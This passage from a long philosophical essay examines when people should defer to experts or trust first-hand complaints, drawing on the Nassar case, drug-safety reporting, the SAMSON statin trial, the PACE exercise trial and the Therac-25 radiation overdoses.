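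An adviser must be able to explain their advice when questioned. In Lackey's example, an oncologist, Matilda, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen the scans and is relying entirely on a brief word from a competent colleague. Lackey thinks Matilda may well know the diagnosis but still shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she couldn't explain it if the patient challenged her. By the same standard, a service manager who reads "no fault found" off a screen is passing on a verdict he can't defend, so the driver should ask to speak to the mechanic who inspected the car.

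Katherine Dormandy objects to preemption in cases where someone already agrees with the expert. If the driver believes that her pads are worn because she heard them grinding, and the mechanic then confirms it, preemption would have her stop basing her belief on the noise. Dormandy thinks she should base it on both reasons, since together they usually make it more probable than the mechanic's word alone. The noise adds nothing if the driver knows that he has already given it full weight, but it does add support if he never heard it, and some if she can't tell whether he did. Keeping her own reasons also protects her if he turns out to be a fraud. Lackey warns that someone who has relied on an authority for everything and never collected her own evidence has nothing to fall back on when she loses faith in him.

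Jäger objects to preemption because people want to understand things as well as believe truths. Good teachers show pupils which of their reasons were good and where the others went wrong, rather than asking them to replace those reasons with the teacher's opinion. Grundmann answers that a layperson can accept the verdict first and work on understanding it afterwards. That order suits Sara, because nothing she says will change Einstein's mind. It suits the driver much less, because if the mechanic tries to explain why the pedal could not have gone soft, she may mention the hill, and he may change his verdict.

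### The doctor who said it was treatment

In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey raises a new problem for both the original and the narrower forms of preemption. As Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, explains, her main example is Larry Nassar, the long-serving doctor of the US women's national gymnastics team, who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women. He told them that the abuse was treatment. Athletic Business' *Parents, Coaches, Others Duped by Nassar's Abuse* quotes a survivor who did not know at the time that it was sexual abuse, only that she "felt really uncomfortable". Lackey's argument runs roughly like this:

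1. A doctor tells his patient that what he is doing is standard treatment.
2. Which treatments are standard is a question within his expertise.
3. If his word preempts her reasons on that question, she may not use them to doubt him.
4. So she is rationally required to believe him while he assaults her.

Nobody can accept the fourth step, so anyone who believes in preemption has to explain why it doesn't follow.

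Discomfort does not always entitle a patient to conclude that something is wrong. Bioethics Today's *Larry Nassar and Medicine's Duty of Self-Regulation* describes its author's experience with a new doctor. The author was delighted with the doctor's care but continually surprised by how much and where he touched them during examinations, and learned only later that he had trained in osteopathy. Because proper treatment can feel strange, patients depend on doctors to tell them what is normal, and Nassar exploited that dependence.

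Hexsel defends preemption by arguing that it applies only when a layperson finds out what an expert believes, and a predatory doctor doesn't believe what he says. This is true but of little use to the patient, who can't tell what the doctor believes. Hexsel also argues that if the assault begins before the doctor offers his explanation, the patient will already have plenty of reasons to distrust it. But to recognise them as reasons, she may need to know what the treatment normally involves, which is the subject on which she is supposed to defer.

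Hexsel's other reply is better. The patient can reason that the doctor will say this is treatment whether he is treating her or assaulting her. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of one, meaning it favours neither possibility. She needs no medical knowledge to see this, so preemption can't rule out her reasoning, and once she sets his statement aside, she is free to use whatever other evidence she has.

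This blocks Lackey's conclusion, but the patient has to suspect abuse before she can ask what an abuser would say. Hexsel thinks an average person could go through the reasoning in seconds, but the survivor's account suggests that a young patient may never begin it. The reply also applies far beyond medicine, since a garage that fitted faulty brake pads would still say the brakes were fine. Anyone who accepts the reply must agree that an expert's word preempts only if he would probably have said something else had the facts been different. To know that, a layperson has to consider the expert's motives and opportunities before she defers, which is much of what Lackey wanted her to do when weighing advice.

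Grundmann offers a different defence in reply to Lackey's earlier example of a trusted pastor who says that women are morally inferior to men. He argues that people may reject an outrageous expert judgment for reasons from outside the expert's field, such as logic, another science or the opinions of other experts. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient can reject this because she would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them. But she can't reject it merely because it sounds absurd, since experts say many true things that sound absurd. For instance, a game-show contestant who has picked one of three doors and seen the host open a losing one raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3 by switching.

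Grundmann is right that shock is a poor guide, but his defence does little to help Nassar's patients. He concedes that in an isolated community, where nobody could learn what other doctors thought, it could be rational to believe the prescription. A girl whose teammates all see the same doctor, and whose parents and coaches trust him, is close to that position. If the other girls stay silent out of shame or confusion, she will also be wrong to think that she would have heard of any problem.

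Jäger argues that predatory experts are not genuine authorities, because an authority must reliably help people reach the truth and these experts deceive them. That definition may be right, but a patient can't use it to tell which kind of doctor she has.

An independent doctor might have been able to tell her. According to Athletic Business, Nassar described his treatment differently to different people and presented it to the medical world as non-invasive. Anyone who heard from both his patients and the doctors he lectured could have noticed the discrepancy at once, though no single patient could.

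### Choosing between experts

If she does get a second opinion and the two doctors disagree, preemption leaves her stuck, as Lackey points out. Each verdict would replace her other reasons, so she would have nothing left with which to choose between them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose, and lists five kinds of evidence that she might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how each deals with the other's
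- whether other experts agree
- what experts think of these two as experts, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Suppose one mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are sound and another tells her that a seal is failing. She can't check most of what they say about seals, but she can notice if one of them answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman thinks this is real evidence of greater expertise, but weak, because people can learn to sound fluent.

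Counting the experts who agree is risky for the same reason as counting complaints. Those who merely repeat one another add no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, and the same applies to ten branches of a garage chain that all consult one bulletin from head office. Qualifications are also a form of agreement, since they show that established experts were satisfied with someone's training.

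Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can use them without already knowing the right answers, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Hardly anyone can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will be able to tell on the day. Similarly, if the second mechanic says that the fluid will drop below the line within a month, the driver can check the level then.

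### An assessor who profits from a clean result

Goldman's test of interests is often the easiest to apply. If two experts disagree and the only difference a novice knows of is that one has a reason to mislead, she should trust the other more. Interests can also distort sincere opinions. An expert who regularly testifies for the defence has a reputation to keep up, and may come to see cases as the defence does.

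Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Suppose that the two groups of drugs were equally good, that the nonprofit studies were always right, and that the companies' studies never reached an unfavourable conclusion about a good drug. Then 38 of every 100 drugs would be bad, and the companies' studies would identify only five of them. Of the 95 drugs that received favourable verdicts, 33 would be bad. A favourable verdict from a company's study would therefore lower the probability that a drug was bad only from 38% to 35%.

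The true effect was probably smaller, since companies may choose to pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to think will succeed. The figures are old and come from one branch of medicine. But the calculation shows that a conflict of interest can make a favorable result almost worthless as evidence.

The same reasoning applies to a garage that inspects brakes it fitted itself, or a company that evaluates its own app. Both can get clean results more often than they should without falsifying anything. The garage can choose a short drive over a long one, and the company can decide that a photo counts as lost only if it stays missing after a restart. The discount should therefore depend on how much freedom the assessor had. It should be small if someone else chose the test and published the result regardless of the outcome.

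An admission of failure from the same assessor should not be discounted in this way. If the garage says it fitted the wrong brake pads, it is speaking against its own interest and has probably checked carefully first.

Interests can also affect the person who complains, for instance if the driver wants the garage to refund her last repair. Goldman notes that both experts in a dispute often have compromising interests, and the novice then learns something only if one clearly has more at stake. A bias shared by a whole profession is even harder to allow for, because the second opinion will have it too.

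### Splitting the bill

Sometimes neither side has more expertise. David Christensen's example is a group of friends who split a restaurant bill. In the version Grundmann uses, five people owe 242 euros and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets 48 euros and the other gets 50. Christensen thinks that if they know they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become much less confident in their own answer, since neither has a reason to suppose that the other made the mistake.

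Now suppose that the second friend, Paul, says 450 euros each. Almost nobody thinks that the first friend should lose confidence in her answer. Grundmann's explanation is that she can see, without relying on her own division, that one person's share can't be larger than the whole bill. Lackey's explanation appeals to what she calls personal information. The first friend knows that she isn't drunk, joking or half asleep, but she can't be nearly so sure that Paul isn't.

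This helps in one case and hardly at all in the other because people usually know whether they are drunk but rarely know that they have forgotten to carry a one. Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose each friend makes a small slip in one sum out of 20, and knowing that she took care might lower the first friend's own rate to one in 22. If they disagree by two euros, the probability that Paul made the slip is then only just over 52%. Now suppose each is too drunk to count, or is joking, one time in 1,000, and what she knows about herself lowers her own figure to one in 10,000. If something that serious must explain the disagreement, the probability that the trouble lies with Paul is about 91%.

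Paul may be able to say the same. If he is sober and serious, he knows it, but he has only her word that she is. When neither answer is absurd enough to settle the matter, both may be reasonable in keeping their views for a while, because each has evidence that the other lacks. The driver and the mechanic could easily be in this position. She knows that she hadn't been drinking, wasn't on the phone and has nothing to gain from complaining, while he knows that he checked all four wheels and didn't copy last year's readings.

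But personal information helps rule out only mistakes that a person would notice. A driver who pressed the wrong pedal would remember being just as sober and careful as one whose brakes failed, so that memory doesn't help show which happened. Patients can likewise sincerely blame a drug for a symptom it didn't cause. The driver's sincerity establishes what she felt, and her sobriety gives some support to her account of what the car did, but neither is evidence about the seal.

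She and the mechanic can also show each other evidence for much of what only one of them knows. Her phone log will show whether she was on a call, and the times on his readings will show whether he measured every wheel. After they compare these, the main thing that only she knows is how the pedal felt.

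## How first-hand reports fare when medicine checks them

A patient who says a tablet made her legs ache is in much the same position as the driver. She knows how her legs feel, but she can't observe the cause. Drug regulators collect a great many reports like hers, and researchers have checked some of them years later to find out which were right.

### Twenty reports of liver failure

Regulators rely on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, pharmacists, nurses and patients voluntarily report suspected drug reactions. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) explain in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* that people need to report any bad outcome, whether or not they blame the drug, because a system that took only recognised reactions would never discover a new one. As a result, the databases also contain many events caused by the patient's illness, diet or surroundings.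 Many reports come from doctors, so they are not strictly first-hand, although the doctor has usually seen the patient.

To find a new reaction among so many reports, regulators compare drugs. Suppose a database holds these reports:

| | Liver failure | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of the drug's reports that name liver failure by the same share for the other drugs:

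$$\text{PRR} = \frac{20 / 1{,}000}{200 / 100{,}000} = \frac{2\%}{0.2\%} = 10$$

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the method on British data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. They counted a drug and a condition as a signal, meaning a possible reaction worth investigating, if there were at least three reports, the ratio was at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. The liver failure example easily meets all three criteria. If this drug's reports were like the rest, only about two would mention liver failure, and the chi-squared statistic is about 148.

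Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. The high share of known reactions suggests that the ratio picks up real ones.

However, the ratio can't show how often a drug causes liver failure, because it compares reports with other reports and doesn't count how many people took the drug. The same reports would give a ratio of 10 whether the drug had ten thousand users or ten million. The ratio also can't show that the drug is the cause. If doctors prescribe the drug for hepatitis, the hepatitis may be causing the liver failure.

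The ratio can change even when the number of liver failures does not. Suppose a newspaper article about rashes prompts 9,000 more reports about the same drug. Liver failure then makes up 20 of 10,000 reports, the ratio falls from 10 to 1, and the signal disappears. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, a 2026 editorial, warns that such an estimate reflects the reporting process as much as the drug, and recommends repeating the analysis in another country's database.

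With the number of users as well, reports can at least set limits on the risk. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, derive two:

- The lower limit is the number of reports of the reaction divided by the number of people treated. It holds as long as affected people generate no more than one report each on average.
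- The upper limit is the number of reports of the reaction divided by all reports on the drug. It holds if treatments lead to no more than one bad episode each on average, and if people report this reaction at least as readily as others.

They tested these limits on Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine suspected of causing narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, in young people. By August 2010, Finland had vaccinated 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 and had received 177 reports about them, one of which named narcolepsy. The limits were therefore about 1.5 and 5,650 cases per million. A later study found 46 cases rather than one, or 67 per million. That rate lay between the limits, but the upper limit was nearly 4,000 times the lower one.

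Such gaps are normal. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. If all 20 reports of liver failure were correct, they would represent about 330 cases at the median rate, or between 110 and 1,000 across the middle half. For specific serious reactions, the median unreported share was lower, at 85%.

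A regulator can't correct the number of reports by multiplying it by a standard factor either. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British reports with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction. Some types had no reports, while others had more reports than recorded admissions.

### What became of the warnings

The best-known attempt to find out how often such warnings are right is Venning's *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (1982). Venning went through the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals and collected 52 reports that seemed to be the first to link a drug with a reaction. Five came from deliberate studies, and the other 47 were anecdotes, in which doctors described one patient or a few. He then searched textbooks, later publications and the British government's files to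 see how the anecdotes had held up over 18 years.

He judged 35 of the 47 (74%) to be correct, but 28 of those had been convincing from the start. There is little doubt about the cause, for example, when a patient collapses immediately after an injection or when her symptoms return each time she takes the drug. Later evidence had confirmed only seven of the 19 reports that did need checking, so the figure for a report that leaves room for doubt is 37% rather than 74%.

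The seven included the first warning that contraceptive pills could cause heart attacks. It took seven years for a study to support that warning, and 13 for doctors generally to accept it. The 12 unconfirmed reports may still have been right. Eight concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and no later publication had linked them to the same drug. This is only weak evidence against those reports, because if five more patients had suffered such a reaction, and each had a 15% chance of being reported, there would still be a 44% chance that none would be reported.

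The other four had the opposite difficulty because they concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women taking the pill. If a million women take the pill and 1% would notice hair loss in any given year anyway, 10,000 cases will occur that year by coincidence. Further anecdotes appeared, but Venning rightly refused to count them as confirmation. By contrast, a single report of five patients convinced him that degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic, caused a kidney disorder called Fanconi syndrome. Very few people take degraded tetracycline and very few get the syndrome, so five people with both would be an extraordinary coincidence.

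Journal editors had also chosen which reports to print, so Venning's figures probably make the reports that reach a regulator look more reliable than they are. Researchers have since had trouble producing comparable figures. Loke and colleagues looked for new suspected reactions, published between 2017 and 2021, that researchers had identified by comparing shares of reports, as in the liver failure example. They found 56, involving 24 drugs. Other publications had cited the original studies a median of seven times, but by June 2023 none of the 56 had received a detailed follow-up. The closest to one was a study of pregnant women taking antiviral drugs, which found no link with bad birth outcomes.

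Earlier work by the same group followed 63 published case reports for almost six years. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. A report that nobody checks stays unconfirmed whether it is right or wrong, so these figures mostly measure how rarely anyone checks. They don't show that the other 60 reports, or all 56 of the newer signals, were false alarms.

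Many of the newer signals may well be wrong, though, because anyone can run hundreds of comparisons on a public database in an afternoon and publish the ones that stand out. In one study described by Loke and colleagues, the reporting figures for 125 randomly chosen drug effects correlated only weakly with the results of systematic reviews. Another study found a good correlation, but it used 15 reactions that already had strong evidence behind them. A high ratio seems to be a better guide when there are other reasons to suspect the drug.

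Starting from harms that turned out to be real makes the reports look far better. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced 18 important reactions back to their discovery and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers drugs that regulators or companies took off the market between 1953 and 2013, and case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of them. So medicine would have missed or delayed many discoveries without such reports, even though many individual reports prove nothing. (Since 2000 the share has fallen to 35%, though of a small number of drugs.)

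### When one case is enough

Doctors usually rank anecdotes near the bottom of the scale of evidence. But Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that a single well-documented case can sometimes prove that a drug did harm. They describe four ways in which this can happen:

- The injury contains the drug. Some patients who take triamterene, which makes the body pass more water, develop kidney stones that consist almost entirely of triamterene.
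- The injury is where only the drug could have caused it, such as an ulcer at the spot in the mouth where someone held an aspirin.
- A test on the patient reproduces the injury. In photopatch testing, for example, doctors put the drug on the skin and shine ultraviolet light on it, with untreated and unlit patches for comparison.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in the product, as when a batch was contaminated.

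If a stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already forming. Without the comparison patches, a doctor reading a photopatch test could mistake irritation for an allergy.

These findings have likelihood ratios enormous enough to overcome almost any prior, because a stone made of triamterene is all but impossible in someone who never took the drug. Aronson and Hauben acknowledge that it still takes a study of many patients to find out how often the drug forms stones. Hauben worked for the drug company Pfizer at the time, but that is no reason to discount the argument, since a drug company gains little from the idea that one patient can prove its product harmful.

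In such a case, the patient's complaint of pain prompts the investigation, but a laboratory's analysis of the stone settles it. Most complaints about drugs are of aches, tiredness or dizziness, which leave nothing to analyse. For these, the closest equivalent is to give the patient the drug again and see whether the symptom returns. Aronson and Hauben note that this works better if the patient doesn't know when she is taking the drug.

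### What complaints miss and what records miss

In hospitals, researchers can compare complaints with the written record of the same patients' care. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) did this in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records* for 5,375 admissions to 14 Dutch hospitals in 2004. Nurses had screened the records for warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Two doctors then independently read each flagged record. They found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by the care rather than the illness.

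The researchers then searched the hospitals' informal complaints, formal complaints, compensation claims and staff incident reports for the same events. Only 18 of the 498 injuries that the hospitals' own doctors had found in written records, or 3.6%, appeared in any of them. Staff had reported ten and patients or their families nine, including one that both had reported.

That figure may be somewhat unfair to patients, because the researchers deliberately included up to 200 people who had died at each hospital. Someone else had to complain on their behalf, and patients' children were involved in about a quarter of the matching reports.

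In the reverse comparison, only 23 of the 422 complaints, claims and incident reports about patients in the sample described an adverse event that the doctors had found. The other 399 could still have been valid. A family might complain about how a doctor spoke to them when the record shows that their father got the wrong dose, and both could be true. The study also used the record as its standard, so a complaint about an injury that nobody had written down would have counted as a failure to match.

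Other researchers have looked for those injuries by asking patients. Weissman and colleagues (2008) interviewed a random sample of people who had recently left hospitals in Massachusetts. For 998 of them, doctors reviewed both the interview and the medical record, using similar methods for each. The interviews revealed at least one adverse event in 23% of patients, and the records in 11%. Agreement between the two was poor, and the interviews also missed some events that were in the records. According to *Patients reveal adverse events in the hospital that are not documented*, a summary from the US government's health research agency, the interviews turned up 21 serious and preventable events that were missing from the records. Some involved symptoms that began only after the patient had gone home, so the hospital could not have recorded them.

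*What Can Hospitalized Patients Tell Us About Adverse Events?*, by Weingart, Pagovich and colleagues (2005), had a similar result on a smaller scale. Its 228 patients experienced 20 adverse events and 13 near misses. The medical record contained just over half of the adverse events and under a third of the near misses, and the hospital's incident reporting system contained none of them.

Hospital patients seldom complain, but they can report a good deal when asked. How accurate they are depends on the question. Schwappach (2008), in *Against the silence*, surveyed patients in two Swiss hospitals about specific problems, and a researcher later telephoned 18 of those who had reported one. After hearing the details, the researcher confirmed 18 of the 30 events these patients had called definite, rejected nine and could not decide about three. The check was limited because the researcher relied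 only on the patients' own fuller accounts.

Ten patients were sure they had had phlebitis, an inflamed vein, from a drip. Five of those reports were rejected because the patients had instead had pain or bruising after staff struggled to insert a needle. These patients were right that their arms hurt but had the diagnosis wrong. Patients were mostly unsure whether staff had cleaned their hands, which was sensible because staff could have done so in the corridor, out of sight. Schwappach had added a "possibly" option after patients in the first trials of the survey resisted giving a plain yes or no. Of the ten events in that category, eight remained unclear even after the interview, so the patients had judged their own uncertainty fairly well.

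### Aches from a dummy tablet

Patients who take statins to lower their cholesterol can report symptoms sincerely and still be badly wrong about the cause. Many stop taking the drugs because of muscle pain or tiredness. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* notes, citing earlier research, that news stories about these side effects increase the number of reports from patients. The number of complaints therefore can't settle whether the drug is to blame.

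The SAMSON trial (Wood, Howard and colleagues, 2020) tested reports of statin side effects in 60 people who had given up the drugs because of side effects that began within two weeks. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month of the following year, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew which tablets contained the statin. The patients scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a smartphone every day.

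| Month | Average symptom score |
|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 |
| Placebo | 15.4 |
| Statin | 16.3 |

Taking a statin raised the score by 8.3 points compared with taking nothing, so the patients had been right that they felt worse on it. But the placebo raised it by 7.4 points, so about 90% of the increase came with taking any tablet, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. Symptoms that come from expecting harm are called a nocebo effect.

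Nothing in these results suggests that the patients imagined or exaggerated their pain. Their scores in placebo months were nearly twice those in months without tablets, and some felt so ill that they had to stop taking the placebos. But the trial undercut their evidence about the cause. A patient might reasonably say, "I took the tablets and my legs ached, then I stopped and they got better." The same thing happened with placebos, so that sequence has a likelihood ratio of about one. She could not have learned this by observing her own legs more carefully, because she had never unknowingly taken a placebo.

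When the researchers showed the patients their own results, half of them went back to taking statins. The trial doesn't prove that statins never cause muscle symptoms, because it tested one statin at a moderate dose, in people whose symptoms had come on quickly, and an average over 60 people could hide one or two who do react. Statins can also, very rarely, destroy muscle tissue, which a blood test can detect.

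Researchers have used a similar method to test people who say that phones, power lines or wireless signals make them ill, a condition known as electromagnetic hypersensitivity. Typically, a participant sits near a device that transmits only some of the time, and reports any symptoms without knowing when it is transmitting. In 2005, Rubin, Das Munshi and Wessely reviewed 31 such experiments, with 725 participants. In 24 of them, participants reacted no differently to a real signal than to no signal. The other seven found some difference, but the original teams could not repeat two of those results, three looked like statistical accidents, and the last two contradicted each other.

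The following year, Rubin and other colleagues tested 60 people who reported sensitivity to mobile phones, exposing them to a real phone signal and a sham one for 50 minutes each. Sixty percent believed a signal was present during the real exposure, compared with 63% during the sham, so their belief was no evidence that a phone was transmitting. Participants did have symptoms, though, and some had severe ones during the sham.

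Short laboratory sessions would miss harm that builds up over months. But many participants said they reacted within minutes, and the experiments tested that claim directly. Their headaches still need treatment, though the evidence gives no reason to expect that removing the phone mast will help.

### Graded exercise for ME/CFS

Exercise is much harder to test in this way because nobody can exercise without knowing it, which is partly why the dispute over graded exercise for ME/CFS has lasted so long. ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) causes severe exhaustion. Many patients also suffer post-exertional malaise, in which even modest effort makes them much worse, sometimes a day or more later. In graded exercise therapy, patients start with activity they can manage and increase it step by step.

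White, Goldsmith and colleagues published the PACE trial, the largest test of the treatment, in 2011. They randomly assigned 641 British patients to specialist medical care alone, or to the same care plus either graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking therapy), or pacing, in which patients adapt their activity to the energy they have. After a year, patients in the exercise group scored 3.2 points better than those with medical care alone on a 33-point fatigue scale, and 9.4 points better on a 100-point scale of physical function. The talking therapy had similar effects, and pacing had none. Serious adverse reactions affected 1% of the exercise group and 1% of those with medical care alone.

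Many patients had a very different experience. In 2011 Kindlon, who works with an Irish patients' association, combined eight surveys covering 4,338 people who had tried graded exercise. Of these, 51% said it had made them worse. Some described going from working part-time to being unable to leave their beds. Patients also complained that doctors put their objections down to a fear of exercise. If the patients were right about the harm, this was a clear case of testimonial injustice.

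Neither figure can replace the other. People harmed by a treatment are more likely to answer a survey from a patients' group, so the 51% could be far above the true rate. Some respondents who got worse would also have done so without exercising, because the illness fluctuates. PACE had a comparison group, which deals with both problems. Its investigators later reported that physical function had declined in fewer patients after graded exercise than after medical care alone. This is the strongest evidence against the view that the treatment commonly does harm.

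But PACE tested one version of the treatment on a limited group of patients. Experienced therapists agreed each step with the patient and could slow down if she got worse. Participants had to be well enough to attend a clinic, and they didn't need to have post-exertional malaise, although most said they did. The trial didn't test what happens when a local gym instructor tells a severely ill patient to push through the pain. A patient who went through that may be right about what happened to her, even if PACE accurately measured the harm among its own participants.

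The trial's evidence of benefit also has problems, because the investigators changed how they would measure success after publishing their plan. Patients needed a physical function score of 65 or less to enter the trial, and the original plan required at least 85 for recovery. The investigators later lowered this threshold to 60, so a patient could meet that part of the definition on the day she joined, although she had to meet other criteria too. Under the new definition, 22% of the exercise group recovered, compared with 7% of those who had medical care alone.

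Alem Matthees, a patient, asked for the data so that others could apply the original definition. The university refused, and in 2016 a tribunal ordered it to release the data. Wilshire and colleagues, including Matthees, then found that under that definition only 4% of the exercise group had recovered, against 3% with medical care alone. On the original measure of improvement, which was less demanding, 21% of the exercise group improved, against 10% with medical care alone. Wilshire and colleagues argued in 2018 that this difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of planned comparisons. The investigators replied that they had changed the main measures before examining the results, with the trial oversight committee's approval, and that the treatments still led to modest improvement.

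The critics have the stronger argument about recovery, because patients should not count as recovered if they are still ill enough to take part in the trial. The argument about improvement is closer. Twice as many patients improved with exercise, and the dispute is about whether chance, or patients knowing which treatment they were getting, could explain the difference.

In 2021 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service, reversed its earlier support for graded exercise and told doctors not to offer programmes built on fixed increases in activity. Its committee rated the trial evidence as low or very low quality, mainly because patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms, and because the trials had not required participants to have post-exertional malaise. The committee also gave weight to patients'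 accounts of harm.

White and 50 other specialists, several of whom had worked on PACE, criticised the guideline in 2023. They argued that NICE had downgraded the trials unfairly, had relied on patients' accounts of harm although the trials found no excess harm, and had described graded exercise as a rigid programme when PACE's therapists adjusted it to each patient. NICE rejected the criticism. A 2019 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, gives the critics some independent support. It concluded that exercise probably reduces fatigue by the end of treatment, but found the evidence on long-term effects and serious harm uncertain.

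Both sides rely on patients' reports of how they feel, and both find reasons to discount the unfavorable ones. If expecting harm can make people feel worse, as it did in SAMSON, expecting a cure can make them report feeling better, and therapists in PACE encouraged patients to believe that exercise would help. Anyone who dismisses reports of harm because patients knew which treatment they were getting has to be just as cautious about the 3.2 points on the fatigue scale, and a critic who thinks those points worthless because nobody was blinded can't treat the 51% as a measurement of harm.

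A measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the treatment would have helped. In PACE's walking test, the exercise group covered about 35 metres more in six minutes than the group given medical care alone. That difference is real but small, and patients who had been practising walking might try harder at the test. Participants also wore activity monitors at the start of the trial, but the investigators decided not to repeat this at the end. A second set of readings would have shown whether patients who said they felt better were doing more, and whether those who said they felt worse were doing less.

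## Complaints about machines and the presumption that the machine works

Machines often keep a record that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which the PACE trial lacked at the end. This should make complaints about machines easier to check. But the record usually belongs to the company that built or runs the machine, and English criminal courts assume that a computer was working properly until somebody gives them a reason to doubt it.

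The presumption that a machine works is a rule about who must prove what. If a court presumes that a speed camera was working, the prosecution doesn't have to show that it was, and a driver who disputes the reading has to produce some evidence of a fault. The presumption settles what the court will assume when nobody has produced evidence, but it isn't evidence that the camera was working. Likewise, the presumption of innocence isn't evidence about whether a particular defendant committed the crime.

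A presumption that a machine works may rest on a fact, such as that speed cameras nearly always work, but that fact already belongs in the prior probability of a fault. A magistrate who starts with a low prior for that reason, then lowers the probability again because the law presumes that cameras work, counts their good record twice.

### The Therac-25

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, was having radiation treatment after breast cancer surgery. When the beam came on, she felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct what happened next. Her skin showed no mark that day, but about two weeks later the hospital's physicist noticed a red patch on her back that matched one on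 her front, as though a burn had gone through her body. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment is about 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had built the machine, the Therac-25. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays took about 100 times as much beam current, so a turntable first had to move the right equipment into the beam's path. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks to guard against mistakes. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of that protection.

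Five more patients received massive overdoses by January 1987. One in Hamilton, Ontario, described an "electric tingling shock" in her hip. A woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, a man felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the operator, who couldn't see or hear him, tried the beam again. Three weeks later, another man at the same hospital saw a flash and heard a sizzling like frying eggs. Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses.

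In Hamilton, however, the operator's screen read "no dose", and in the first Tyler accident it showed 6 of 202 units delivered, with the message "Malfunction 54", which no manual at the hospital explained. The radiation had overwhelmed the detectors, so a huge dose registered as a tiny one. Operators were also used to harmless stoppages, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 on some days.

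AECL told both Yakima and Tyler that the machine could not have given an overdose. Its replies amounted to this argument:

1. The machine's safeguards rule out an overdose.
2. When engineers test the machine, it works properly.
3. No other hospital has had such an injury.
4. So the machine did not cause this one.

Very little evidence supported the first premise. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. Anyone who took that as the prior could hardly learn from a complaint, because even evidence that multiplied the odds by a million would raise the probability only to 0.4%. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it never reproduced the fault, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Yakima's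 physicist later wrote that this claim was why the staff there had not believed a patient had been overdosed. They had even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin.

The third premise was false. By the time of the first Tyler accident, AECL had itself investigated the Hamilton injury, Yakima had written to it, and the Marietta patient had sued. Leveson and Turner also found that the company had no way to follow up reports of suspected accidents. Each hospital believed that its case was the only one, which was another instance of the fallacy of centrality. AECL contributed to the error, because its assurance made the apparent absence of other complaints count as evidence against the hospital's own.

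Testers did fail to find a fault in the Therac-25, but this proved almost nothing about whether it was safe. After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. An independent firm then found no electrical fault. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and the second accident happened four days later.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. On both occasions she had entered "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" for electron and carried on. They eventually found that the malfunction depended on speed. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and if someone corrected the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within that time, part of the program did not register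 the change. A beginner would rarely be quick enough, and Hager himself had to practise. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster. The company then measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

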